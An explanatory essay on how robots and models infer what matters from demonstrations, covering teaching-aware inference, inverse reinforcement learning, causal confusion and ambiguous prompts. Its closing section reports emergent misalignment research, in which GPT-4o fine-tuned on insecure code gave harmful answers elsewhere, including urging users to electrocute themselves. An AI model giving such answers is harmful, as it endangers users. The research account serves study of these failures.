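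A helpful teacher takes that inference into account. If the teacher would accept any colour, showing the same ball twice would leave the learner only 10 per cent confident in the right answer, while showing two different colours would make the learner certain. There are three ways to repeat a colour and six ways to show two different ones in order, so under the teacher's rule, this teacher shows green twice with probability 0.1/(3 × 0.1 + 6), or one in 63. The learner's odds for "green" after seeing it twice therefore rise to 63 to 1. After another round of this reasoning they are 387 to 1, and they keep rising without limit, so the learner approaches certainty that a teacher who repeats green wants only green.

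To test whether people teach and learn like this, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. As teachers, students saw the rectangle and marked points to help someone else work out where it was. The computer showed whether each point was inside or outside the rectangle. The model predicts that a teacher using two inside points will put them in opposite corners. This is like showing two balls that differ in every irrelevant feature, because opposite corners show how far the rectangle extends in both directions.

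Students acting as teachers strongly favoured the corners of the rectangle, which held 87 per cent of their inside points after adjustment for area. Of their outside points, 97 per cent were close to the rectangle's edge, again adjusted for area, where they ruled out slightly larger rectangles. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves showed no clear preference for corners. These two groups differed both in who chose the points and in whether anyone was teaching. Whichever difference caused this, the result shows that people consider where examples come from.

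Teaching also changes how people carry out a task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some people to reach a goal on a grid of coloured tiles, and others to show an observer which colours were safe to walk on. The second group often took routes that crossed more of the safe colours, even when a shorter route was available. These detours helped learning algorithms infer which colours were safe, including algorithms that were not designed to treat the routes as teaching.

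In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani tried the idea with two simulated robots, one teaching the other to arrange blocks. In their example, a green block and a red block are close together, and the teacher wants the blue block to be next to the green one. If the teacher moved the blue block, it would end up close to both others, and the learner could not tell which one mattered. The teacher can avoid this ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one instead.

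During training, the teacher robot received an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from the movements it had just made. The learner received a similar reward for recognising its own goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues report that this pair reduced ambiguity and learned faster than ordinary robots, especially with few demonstrations. But the teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether it had inferred the right goal, so the experiment shows that clearer demonstrations help but does not show that demonstrations alone were sufficient.

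### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A robot that assumes it has a careful teacher can draw the wrong conclusion when the person is only doing a task. In the earlier example of the red, green and blue balls, suppose the robot initially considers "any colour" 12 times as likely as each single colour. The person would accept any colour but twice grips the nearest ball, which happens to be green each time.

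If the robot assumes the examples were chosen at random, the odds after two green demonstrations are 12 to 9, or 4 to 3, in favour of "any colour", which is correct. If it assumes a helpful teacher, the odds settle at 3 to 2 in favour of "green". It then gets the rule wrong because it assumes the person chose green to teach the rule, when green was only convenient.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan ask whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is teaching it or that they are not. They consider a person and a robot who both benefit when the robot does what the person wants. A *literal* person acts without trying to teach, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, which takes the person's behaviour at face value. Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic person paired with a literal robot does at least as well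 as a literal person paired with a robot that assumes the person is teaching.

The proof has two steps:

1. By definition, the literal robot gives the best response to a literal person. A robot that looks for lessons in the same behaviour can therefore do no better, and may do worse.
2. A pedagogic person chooses actions to help the literal robot. That robot therefore does at least as well with the pedagogic person as with the literal one.

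A literal robot therefore still benefits from a teacher's better examples even if it fails to notice the teacher, while a robot that wrongly assumes it has a teacher can be misled by ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan's tests with human data supported this conclusion. The theorem compares the outcomes of the two mistakes, but not how often a robot would make each one. Assuming a teacher can still be the better choice when people nearly always teach deliberately and in the way the robot expects.

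### Children and unnecessary actions

Research on children's imitation has tested a related case, in which the possibly irrelevant feature is part of an action. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. Later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her with her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

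Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants copy an unusual method only when the adult seems to have chosen it. Like the teacher in the room with only green balls, an adult whose hands are busy has no easy alternative, so her using her head is little evidence that the head matters. This explanation depends on infants considering options that the demonstrator did not choose.

Other researchers doubt that 14-month-olds reason this way. In *Imitation in Infancy*, Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), including Bekkering, who co-wrote the original study, argued that infants copy the head touch when they can match the adult's movements with their own. In the original experiment, the adult with free hands rested them on the table, as infants do when they lean forward to touch a light with their heads. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suggested instead that the blanket distracts infants from the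 action. The dispute is mainly about why infants copied less in the blanket condition, and it weakens the case that they were judging which features were relevant.

Infants also seem to respond to signs that someone is teaching them. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and others in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container while calling a ten-month-old's name and looking back and forth between the infant and the container. When the adult then hid the toy under a second container in full view, infants often kept searching under the first. They made this mistake much less often when the adult didn't give those signals. One interpretation is that the signals led infants to treat the first location as something they were meant to learn, rather than just where the toy had been.

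Older children can copy too much even when they have good evidence that an action is unnecessary. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil first trained children aged three to five to point out unnecessary actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes using both necessary and unnecessary steps. Many of them copied the unnecessary steps, and kept doing so even after the experimenters told them to leave out anything silly.

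Copying every step can be sensible if the demonstrator is a helpful teacher, who would normally leave out steps that do nothing. But this cannot fully explain why the children kept copying those steps after being told to skip them. Lyons and colleagues propose that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as part of how it works. Other researchers think children copy for social reasons, because they take the unnecessary steps to be the proper way to do the task. On that view, a child may know that tapping the box does nothing to open it and still believe that tapping is part of what the adult wants.

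## Reading a demonstration as a choice among options

If the teacher drives past a nearby blue ball to grip a green one farther away, the extra effort is evidence that the teacher cares about colour. A learner that only eliminates hypotheses misses this evidence, because it ignores what else the teacher could have taken and how much effort each option would have required. The evidence in such choices is the most serious objection to the claim that demonstrations cannot show which features matter.

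The size principle only partly answers the objection, because it assumes that the teacher is equally likely to pick any object they want, and people usually take whatever is nearest or cheapest. To learn from the effort or money a person spends on a choice, the robot needs hypotheses about how much the person wants something, not just whether they want it.

### Rewards, weights and noisy choices

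A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Researchers often assume that the score is a weighted sum of features, so an irrelevant feature is one with a weight of zero. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot arm that attaches a chair leg. The designers tell the robot which features might matter, such as the angle of the leg, the robot's distance from the chair and the direction the chair faces. The robot has to work out the weights, and it should weight the leg's angle more than the chair's direction.

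*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a program receives rewards and looks for behaviour that earns more of them. The learner needs a model of how people choose. In a common model, *noisy rationality*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(reward), which is e raised to the power of the option's reward. People who choose this way usually take the best option, and when they don't, they mostly take one that is almost as good.

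### Two balls at different distances

Suppose a red ball lies 1 m away and a green one 3 m away, and each metre costs 1. Let *w* be how much more a green ball is worth to the person than a red one. The red ball has a reward of −1 and the green one a reward of *w* − 3, so the person takes the green ball with probability

exp(*w* − 3) / (exp(*w* − 3) + exp(−1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − *w*)).

The probability that the person takes the green ball is 0.12 if colour is worth nothing and 0.88 if green is worth 4. Seeing the person take it therefore raises the odds that green is worth 4 rather than nothing by a factor of about 7.4. Two such choices raise the odds by a factor of about 55.

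The choice is informative because the green ball is farther away. If the balls swapped places, the person would take the green one with probability 0.88 at a weight of 0 and almost 1 at a weight of 4, so taking it would shift the odds between the two weights by a factor of only 1.13.

Choices can also provide evidence that the person does not care about colour. For example, they might take the red ball when it is nearer and the green ball when that one is nearer.

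| How much more green is worth | Probability of taking red at 1 m over green at 3 m | Probability of taking green at 1 m over red at 3 m | Probability of both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (prefers red) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The two choices favour a weight of 0 over a strong preference for either colour by about 6.5 to 1. They barely distinguish 0 from 1, because a slight preference for green seldom outweighs two metres of walking. Even 20 choices, ten in each arrangement, would favour 0 over 1 by only about 3 to 1. Placing the balls at equal distances would raise this to about 11 to 1 if the person took each colour ten times.

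The robot can never establish that the weight is exactly zero, but it doesn't need to, because a weight of 0.1 means the person would walk only about 10 cm farther for a green ball.

This approach avoids the all-or-nothing assumption of the wildcard language, but it still depends on how the designers describe colour. If the only colour feature is "green or not", they have assumed that the person values all other colours equally. If each of 100 colours has its own weight, the designers can learn nothing about purple balls from choices between red and green ones unless they also assume that the weights are related.

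A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. If someone always takes the better option, walking to the green ball shows only that green is worth at least 2, but if they sometimes make mistakes and walk to it 88 per cent of the time, their choices show that it is worth 4. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for people comparing two courses of action: perfect comparisons reveal only which option is better, while noisy ones also reveal by how much. They caution that learning the size of the difference this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

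### When every option is green

Now suppose both balls are green. The nearer one has a reward of *w* − 1 and the farther one *w* − 3, so the person takes the nearer one with probability

exp(*w* − 1) / (exp(*w* − 1) + exp(*w* − 3)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

As with the size principle, no number of demonstrations in this room will show whether green is worth 0, 4 or 4,000, because its weight cancels out. The objection to elimination therefore holds only when the options differ in the feature in question.

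A feature can vary from one demonstration to the next even if the person cares about it. Suppose the room contains only red balls on Monday and only green balls on Tuesday, and the person takes one each day. A robot with the wildcard language treats each demonstration as proof that the object is acceptable, so it would conclude that colour is irrelevant. A robot that uses the choice model treats each demonstration as evidence that the object was the best one available. It would learn nothing about colour, since the person may much prefer green and have taken a red ball on Monday only because there were no green ones.

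If the person can also leave empty-handed, choosing to take a green ball shows that it was probably worth the walk. But this reveals only the ball's total value, not how much of it comes from the colour. The same problem arises when two features always occur together. If every green ball in the room is also the lighter one, the choices reveal only the combined value of the two features. A learned reward function can then rely on the wrong feature. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) looks for this failure in trained systems.

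The robot also needs to know what the options were. For a moving arm, the options include every path the arm could have taken, which are too many to list. Mehta and Losey have the robot generate alternatives by slightly deforming the path the person showed, and train it to give the original path a higher reward than the alternatives. These comparisons can show that the angle of a chair leg matters, because a different path can tilt the leg. But changing the path never changes the chair's colour, so the comparisons cannot show whether colour matters.

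A mistake about which options the person considered can be serious. If the person never noticed the nearer red ball, walking to the green one is not evidence about colour, but the robot will take it as evidence of a colour preference.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. Even a person who saw both balls and took the nearer one may have paid no attention to colour, which is different from not caring about it.

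### Choices that lead to other choices

In most tasks, an action matters partly for what it makes possible later. A *policy* describes what someone does in every situation, or *state*. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, so it is close to 1 for a patient person.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. They assumed that the learner knows the whole policy and how actions change the state, and that the person never makes mistakes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A reward function *R* fits the policy π exactly when, for every action *a*,

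(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from each state if the person follows the policy. The inequality means the person could never do better by taking action *a* once and then returning to the policy.

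A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition. If nothing matters to a person, every policy is optimal, so no demonstration can rule out this explanation, just as none can rule out "any object" in concept learning. Noisy rationality removes this particular problem, because a person who cared about nothing would choose at random and would not take the nearer ball 88 per cent of the time.

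Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This gives the learner an answer, but only by preferring some of the reward functions that fit the actions over others. Amin and Singh instead wanted to reduce the number of reward functions that fit.

### Watching the same person in several environments

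Amin and Singh describe a maze in which someone always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is also slightly rewarding and the person passes through it whenever that does not lengthen the route. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this maze. If an experimenter moves the walls and *x* becomes too far away, the person may go to *y* instead, which would show that *y* is rewarding and roughly how its value compares with that of *x*.

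Some ambiguity remains in every maze. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh regard this as harmless, like measuring a price in cents instead of dollars. They prove that an experimenter who can arrange any consequences for the person's actions can find everything else about the reward function to any desired precision, unless all the rewards are equal. The method has two stages:

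1. The experimenter offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst.
2. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between that state and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two.

Each experiment can test many states at once, and each answer in the second stage halves the remaining range. With six states, 13 experiments are enough to place each state to within 1 per cent of the distance between worst and best. The proof assumes that the person always chooses optimally and that the experimenter sees the person's whole policy.

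Amin and Singh accept that such complete control is unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the learner saw behaviour in only one maze, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible worked better.

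Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when people choose noisily, observing them in a single environment still leaves one unknown number for each state. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. The four choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the learner observes only 30 independent numbers, and ten remain unknown.

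These unknowns arise because a choice combines an immediate reward with the value of what follows. Suppose a person chooses between a green ball and a red ball at the same distance, and taking the green one leads to a biscuit one step later. From how often the person takes each ball, the robot works out that the green option is worth 4 more than the red one. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, then

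*w* + 0.9 × (value of the biscuit) = 4.

The person may love green and not care about biscuits, or the reverse. If a less patient person with the same tastes has a discount factor of 0.5 and values the green option at only 2.4 more, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the biscuit is worth 4 and green only 0.4.

Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, can determine all the rewards up to a constant. The learner must know the discount factors, the consequences of each action, the amount of noise and the exact choice probabilities, and the reward function must be the same in both cases. Knowing the amount of noise fixes the scale of the rewards, which Amin and Singh's method does not determine.

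The size of the difference between the two cases matters in practice. If the second person's discount factor were 0.8, the green option would be worth 3.6 more. If a small error led the robot to estimate this figure as 3.5, it would value the biscuit at 5 and green at −0.5, and conclude that the person dislikes green.

Sometimes two environments are too similar for even perfect data to show which reward function a person has. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this happens. Certain changes to a reward function leave behaviour in an environment unchanged. If the same change has no effect on behaviour in either environment, watching both will not reveal it.

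Observing one person in one environment can be enough to learn the rewards if there is a fixed deadline, because the number of steps left falls while the rewards stay the same. Cao and colleagues show that this works if the learner knows what the final state is worth and the person's possible actions are varied enough. They also point out that behaviour cannot reveal the reward of a state the person can never reach. In the room with only green balls, the robot could watch patient and impatient people walk any distance and still not learn what a red ball is worth to them.

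### When the ambiguity matters

The missing information about the weight on green matters only if the robot later has to choose between colours. If the robot only ever works among green balls, that weight cancels out of its choices, just as it does out of the person's.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. A source of data is sufficient for a task if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in the task. They find that most kinds of data they consider pass if the task is to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Perfect comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the learner then needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

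Abbeel and Ng (2004) show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can perform almost as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the robot obtains the same average amount of each feature as the expert, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. The robot therefore doesn't need the weights as long as it can match the expert. But matching the share of green balls in one room doesn't establish whether green is worth a long walk in another.

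Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards that fit a person's choices equally well in one environment can imply different values after even a modest change to that environment. Suppose a person reaches into a box that is equally likely to produce a green ball or a red one, and the person's choices show that reaching in is worth 2. Green could be worth 4 and red 0, green 0 and red 4, or both 2. All three possibilities give the same value for that box, but for a new box that produces green nine times out of ten, they give 3.6, 0.4 and 2.

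More extreme values for the two colours could give the new box any value and still fit everything the person did with the old one. By the theorem, this can happen wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change. Skalse and colleagues note that the result relies on the assumption that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. They also suggest combining data from several environments. For example, if the person's choices showed that the new box was worth 3.6, the robot could work out that green is worth 4 and red is worth nothing.

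### Telling wants from mistakes

All these methods assume that the learner knows how people turn what they want into actions. If the learner does not know how noisy the person's choices are, it can allow for this by modeling the probability that the person chooses an option as proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.

In the scene with a red ball at 1 m and a green one at 3 m, the person takes the green ball 12 per cent of the time. This fits both someone with a β of 1 who does not care about colour and someone with a β of 4 to whom green is worth 1.5. Swapping the balls would distinguish these two people, because the first would take the green ball, now the nearer one, 88 per cent of the time and the second would almost always take it.

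However, a third explanation fits both scenes. The person may enjoy walking, with a reward of 1 per metre, but have a β of −1, which makes them tend to choose whatever they want less. Reversing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no further scene can rule out this explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows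 what the person would do in every state.

An obvious reply is that such explanations are absurd and that a learner should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
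- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

These three explanations are simple because a program can build each of them from any explanation that fits the behaviour. The program uses that explanation to calculate what the person does, and a few more lines turn the result into any of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits, assuming a reasonable programming language in which those extra steps are short. Someone could design a language that gave the true explanation the shortest program, but they would have to know the true explanation first.

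Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation must be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. This argument is plausible but unproven, and their result about opposites does not depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

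People still judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Even a quite weak assumption, such as that β is positive and so people tend to choose what they want more, rules out the person who enjoys walking but avoids it. But the robot cannot learn this assumption from demonstrations.

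Other researchers have tried to describe human mistakes more accurately. Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with their biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be fully accurate, so they study how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models led to large errors and more accurate models reduced them.

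Suppose a person does not care about colour but always takes the ball on the right. In ten scenes, the ball on the right happens to be green and 3 m away, while the one on the left is red and 1 m away. Each choice multiplies the odds that green is worth 4 by 7.4, so after ten choices the odds have risen by a factor of about 485 million, and the robot is almost certain of a preference that the person does not have.

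A good fit to the data would not reveal the mistake. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, some reward function will fit any policy that gives every action some chance under the standard noisy model, whether or not the person chooses that way. Varying the positions of the balls would show that side matters and colour does not. The robot could then give "on the right" a large weight and predict the person's choices very well, but it still could not tell whether the person wants balls from the right or only reaches for them out of habit. The difference does not matter if the robot's job is to imitate the person, but if its job is to fetch balls for them, it may keep walking past nearer ones for no reason.

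## What trained systems do with features left open

The learners described so far all start with a set of hypotheses or a list of features that an engineer has written down. A *neural network* has no such list. It is a formula with very many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as an arm movement. Training changes these numbers in small steps, each reducing the error on the demonstrations, and ends with one function that fits the demonstrations well.

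Usually a great many functions other than the one a network learns would fit the demonstrations just as well. Candidate elimination keeps track of all the functions that fit, so a robot that uses it can detect that the demonstrations leave open whether to pick up a blue cube. A network keeps only the function that training happened to reach, so it will do something with the blue cube even if no demonstration had any bearing on cubes.

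### How training breaks a tie

Suppose a robot has to pull a book off a shelf. If another book lies on top, it should pull vertically, and otherwise horizontally. In every demonstration with a stacked book the background happens to be dark, and in every other demonstration it is white. The network has only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

output = *a* × stack + *b* × background.

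Here "stack" is +1 if there is a stacked book and −1 if not, and "background" is +1 for dark and −1 for white. The right output is +1 for a vertical pull and −1 for a horizontal one.

The two inputs are always equal, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit every demonstration perfectly. If both start at zero, each training step changes them by the same amount, and they end at ½ each. For a stacked book in front of a white background, the output is then ½ − ½ = 0, which favors neither option.

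Now suppose the background fills most of the picture and reaches the network as a stronger signal, +3 or −3. Changing *b* now affects the output three times as much as changing *a*, so each training step moves *b* three times as far. Training ends at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. For the stacked book in front of a white background, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the robot pulls horizontally and the top book falls.

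The demonstrations contain the same information in both cases, and elimination would leave a tie in both. Training breaks the tie according to signal strength, which is unrelated to what the teacher wants. In a network with millions of adjustable numbers, their starting values and the network's design can also affect the outcome, and there is no comparably simple formula for the result.

### The Bookshelf task

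In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave a real robot arm almost exactly this task, which they call Bookshelf, and recorded 120 demonstrations in three groups.

| Demonstrations | Book on top? | Background | Correct pull | Pull if the robot goes by the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | White | Horizontal | Horizontal |
| 40 | Yes | Dark | Vertical | Vertical |
| 20 | Yes | White | Vertical | Horizontal |

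They trained a network on most of these and tested it 25 times in front of a white background, with small changes to the other books on the shelves. It succeeded in 44 per cent of the trials. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell.

This is a *spurious correlation*, a match between a feature and the wanted behaviour that holds in the training data but is not part of what the person wants. Elimination only partly explains the failure, because the correlation was not perfect. The last 20 demonstrations contradict the rule "go by the background", so a robot choosing between the two simple rules would discard it after seeing the first of them. Even the network with two adjustable numbers would eventually get this right, since only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 fit all three groups.

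A large network can represent more complicated rules, such as "go by the background, except in these 20 scenes", which fits all 120 demonstrations but fails when someone rearranges the books. So if the hypothesis space is large enough, the demonstrations do not rule out a bad rule. Agia and colleagues found that their network had enough capacity to fit its training data accurately, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test whether it had learned such a rule.

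Agia and colleagues improved the robot by removing demonstrations. They used an *influence function*, which estimates how a network's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining the network each time. With it, they worked out which demonstrations had made the robot's actions more likely in failed trials and which in successful ones. The demonstrations linked to failure showed horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations on this basis and trained a new network, it succeeded in 84 per cent of 25 trials.

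These percentages correspond to 11 and 21 successes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 27 to 63 per cent and 65 to 94 per cent. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 40 points.

The second network learned from fewer demonstrations than the first, none of them new. The extra information came from a record of which trials failed. Such a record can also be ambiguous. Demo-SCORE, another method that Agia and colleagues tried, trains a classifier to distinguish failed trials from successful ones. The classifier apparently associated failure with the stacked book, because the failed trials had it in common. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would have strengthened the correlation with the background.

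In *Masked Imitation Learning* (2022), a robot arm has to go to the place just after a standing orange book. During training, a blue stack of books is always behind the orange one, so "go to the orange book" and "go to the blue stack" describe every demonstration equally well. Separating the two rules requires data in which the books and stacks are paired differently, which the researchers also collected.

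### Brake lights, laptops and distractors

A trained system shows *causal confusion* when it bases an action on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's reason for it. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019). A network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and its view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. It can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network may fail to brake for a pedestrian. A network whose view excludes the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

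As with the bookshelf, some of the data contradict the wrong rule, because the light is still off when the driver first brakes. But if the driver holds the brake for 50 video frames, the rule is right about 49 of them. Candidate elimination would discard the rule for that one mistake. Ordinary training reduces the average error, and a rule that is right 98 per cent of the time already has a low average error.

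The same thing happens when a system learns what a person wants instead of which action to take. Bobu and colleagues (2020) described a robot that mistook demonstrations of avoiding a person for demonstrations of avoiding a laptop. A robot can make this mistake whenever the demonstrated path keeps clear of both.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2022) studied *reward models*, networks that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They found that a reward model can learn the wrong reward because of distractor features, which correlate with what people prefer but are not the reason for it. Such a model may predict new choices of the same kind almost perfectly and still produce bad behaviour when a robot tries to maximise its reward. As in Steiner's imagined design, the search for a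 high score can lead far from the data, to cases where a distractor no longer correlates with what people prefer.

### What larger robot models have changed

The networks that control robots have become much larger since then, and many now learn from a wide range of tasks before anyone teaches them a particular one. This might help, since a model that has seen thousands of tablecloths could have learned that they rarely matter.

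Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, worked with π₀, a pretrained robot model with 3.3 billion adjustable numbers. The network in the Bookshelf experiment belonged to a class of much smaller models, with around 24 million. In their Box Return task, the robot should drag a box back into place, or lift it across if there is an obstacle. The demonstrations again came in three groups, in a ratio of about 3:2:1:

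- *In the largest*, there was a dark tablecloth with clutter and no obstacle, and the demonstrator dragged the box.
- *In the middle one*, there was a light tablecloth with an obstacle and no clutter, and the demonstrator lifted the box.
- *In the smallest*, there were both clutter and an obstacle, and the demonstrator lifted the box.

The pretrained model could still associate dragging with the tablecloth or the clutter, and it sometimes dragged the box into the obstacle. Selecting demonstrations by influence gave the third group more weight, and success rose from 52 to 74 per cent. The 74 per cent figure needs some caution, because Xu and colleagues describe 25 trials for each task and no whole number of successes out of 25 gives that percentage.

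Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π₀ (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) on two of their other tasks, and found that it did not simply ignore bad or fragile demonstrations. In one of these tasks, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin into place, and in 40 it first picked the bin up and moved it closer. Both methods worked, so the demonstrations did not show that either was better. The researchers' smaller network copied the majority and always slid the bin. When they changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the camera could not detect, the network failed every time. Networks trained on selected demonstrations picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

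A network sometimes mixes different ways of doing a task instead of choosing one. In another of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a two-armed robot had to stack bowls. About a third of the demonstrations started with the left arm and the rest with the right, and either order was fine. The trained robot sometimes reached for different bowls with both arms at once, then hesitated or got stuck. A person who did not know which order the teacher preferred would have picked one and finished the job.

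The main change since the brake-light example is that researchers can now trace such a failure to particular demonstrations, even in a large model. For 50 tasks, Xu and colleagues cut the computing time this takes from about 8,000 GPU hours to about 26. But the method still needs trials in which the robot fails, so it can reveal a wrong interpretation only after it has caused a failure.

### Prompts that fit two rules

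Language models can learn from demonstrations without further training. A user puts a few examples with the right answers in the prompt and adds a new case, and the model continues the pattern. This is called *in-context learning*. It makes ambiguity easy to study because researchers can write examples that fit exactly two rules.

Suppose that in a prompt of labelled film reviews, every positive review ends with an exclamation mark and every negative one with a full stop. The model's label for an angry review that ends with an exclamation mark then shows whether it is using sentiment or punctuation. Tamkin and colleagues (2022) and Si and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments with similarly ambiguous prompts. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and reports that GPT models systematically prefer some features to others, such as sentiment to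 lexical markers. It also describes GPT-3's preference for functions whose output rises with the input, a preference that demonstrations could shift.

A trained system's tendency to sort reviews by sentiment rather than punctuation is useful if the user wants that, but a user who wants to sort by punctuation will get wrong answers, and adding more examples of the same kind will not help.

The reason follows from a theory in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026). The theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which task from its original training the model is facing. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the error from confusing tasks shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the rival task hardest to distinguish from the right one.

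One of the assumptions is that the examples distinguish every pair of tasks. If two rules give the same label to every review in the prompt, and the reviews themselves are equally likely under both rules, the examples don't change the odds between them. Those odds then depend only on the model's original training and any instruction in the prompt.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention that some answers told users to electrocute themselves and some called for the eradication of humanity.

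*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the main figures from the original experiment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The model therefore behaved normally in most of its answers, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the questions.

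The topic of the request is left open here, as colour is in the room with the balls. All 6,000 examples were about code, so they fit both "do harm when someone asks for code" and "do harm whatever someone asks for". The second reading is over-general, but no further example of insecure code can contradict it. The model's earlier training included a great deal of harmless behaviour on other topics, but the fine-tuning data included none.

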